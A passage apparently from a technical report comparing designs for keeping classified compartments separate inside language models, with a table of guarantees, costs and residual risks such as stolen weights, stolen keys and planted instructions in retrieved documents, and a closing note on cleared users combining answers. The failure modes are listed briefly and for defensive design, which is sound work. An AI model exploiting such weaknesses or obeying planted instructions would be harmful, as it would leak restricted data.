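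| An adapter for each combination of compartments | Restricted data have no influence | Retrain every adapter that used it | Up to 2ⁿ adapters | Misfiled reports |
| Two balanced models | A limit on how far one model can favour a word | Retrain about half the system | Two models run for every answer | Secrets in both partitions, stolen weights |
| Key-gated adapters | Text after the key cannot change the choice of adapter | Retrain both adapters | Small | Traces in the defended adapter, stolen keys |
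| Shared weights that learn permissions | None | Retrain the model | Wrong refusals | Anything in the weights |
| Steering how a model uses its prompt | None | Delete the document | Small | Restricted text in the prompt |
| Retrieval with permissions applied first | Restricted documents have no influence | Delete the document and its copies | Longer prompts, less of the ministry's own style | Wrong labels, planted instructions, logs |

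All of these guarantees concern people who lack a clearance. If an officer is cleared for three compartments, everything in them belongs to P, and noninterference doesn't limit what the officer can infer from it. The officer can put the same question to each compartment and combine the answers, and two colleagues with different clearances can do the same by sharing theirs. If the collection programme can be identified only by combining reports from three compartments, separating them will stop the model from connecting the reports during training. To stop a person from connecting them, an agency would have to limit who holds all three clearances or monitor what those people ask.
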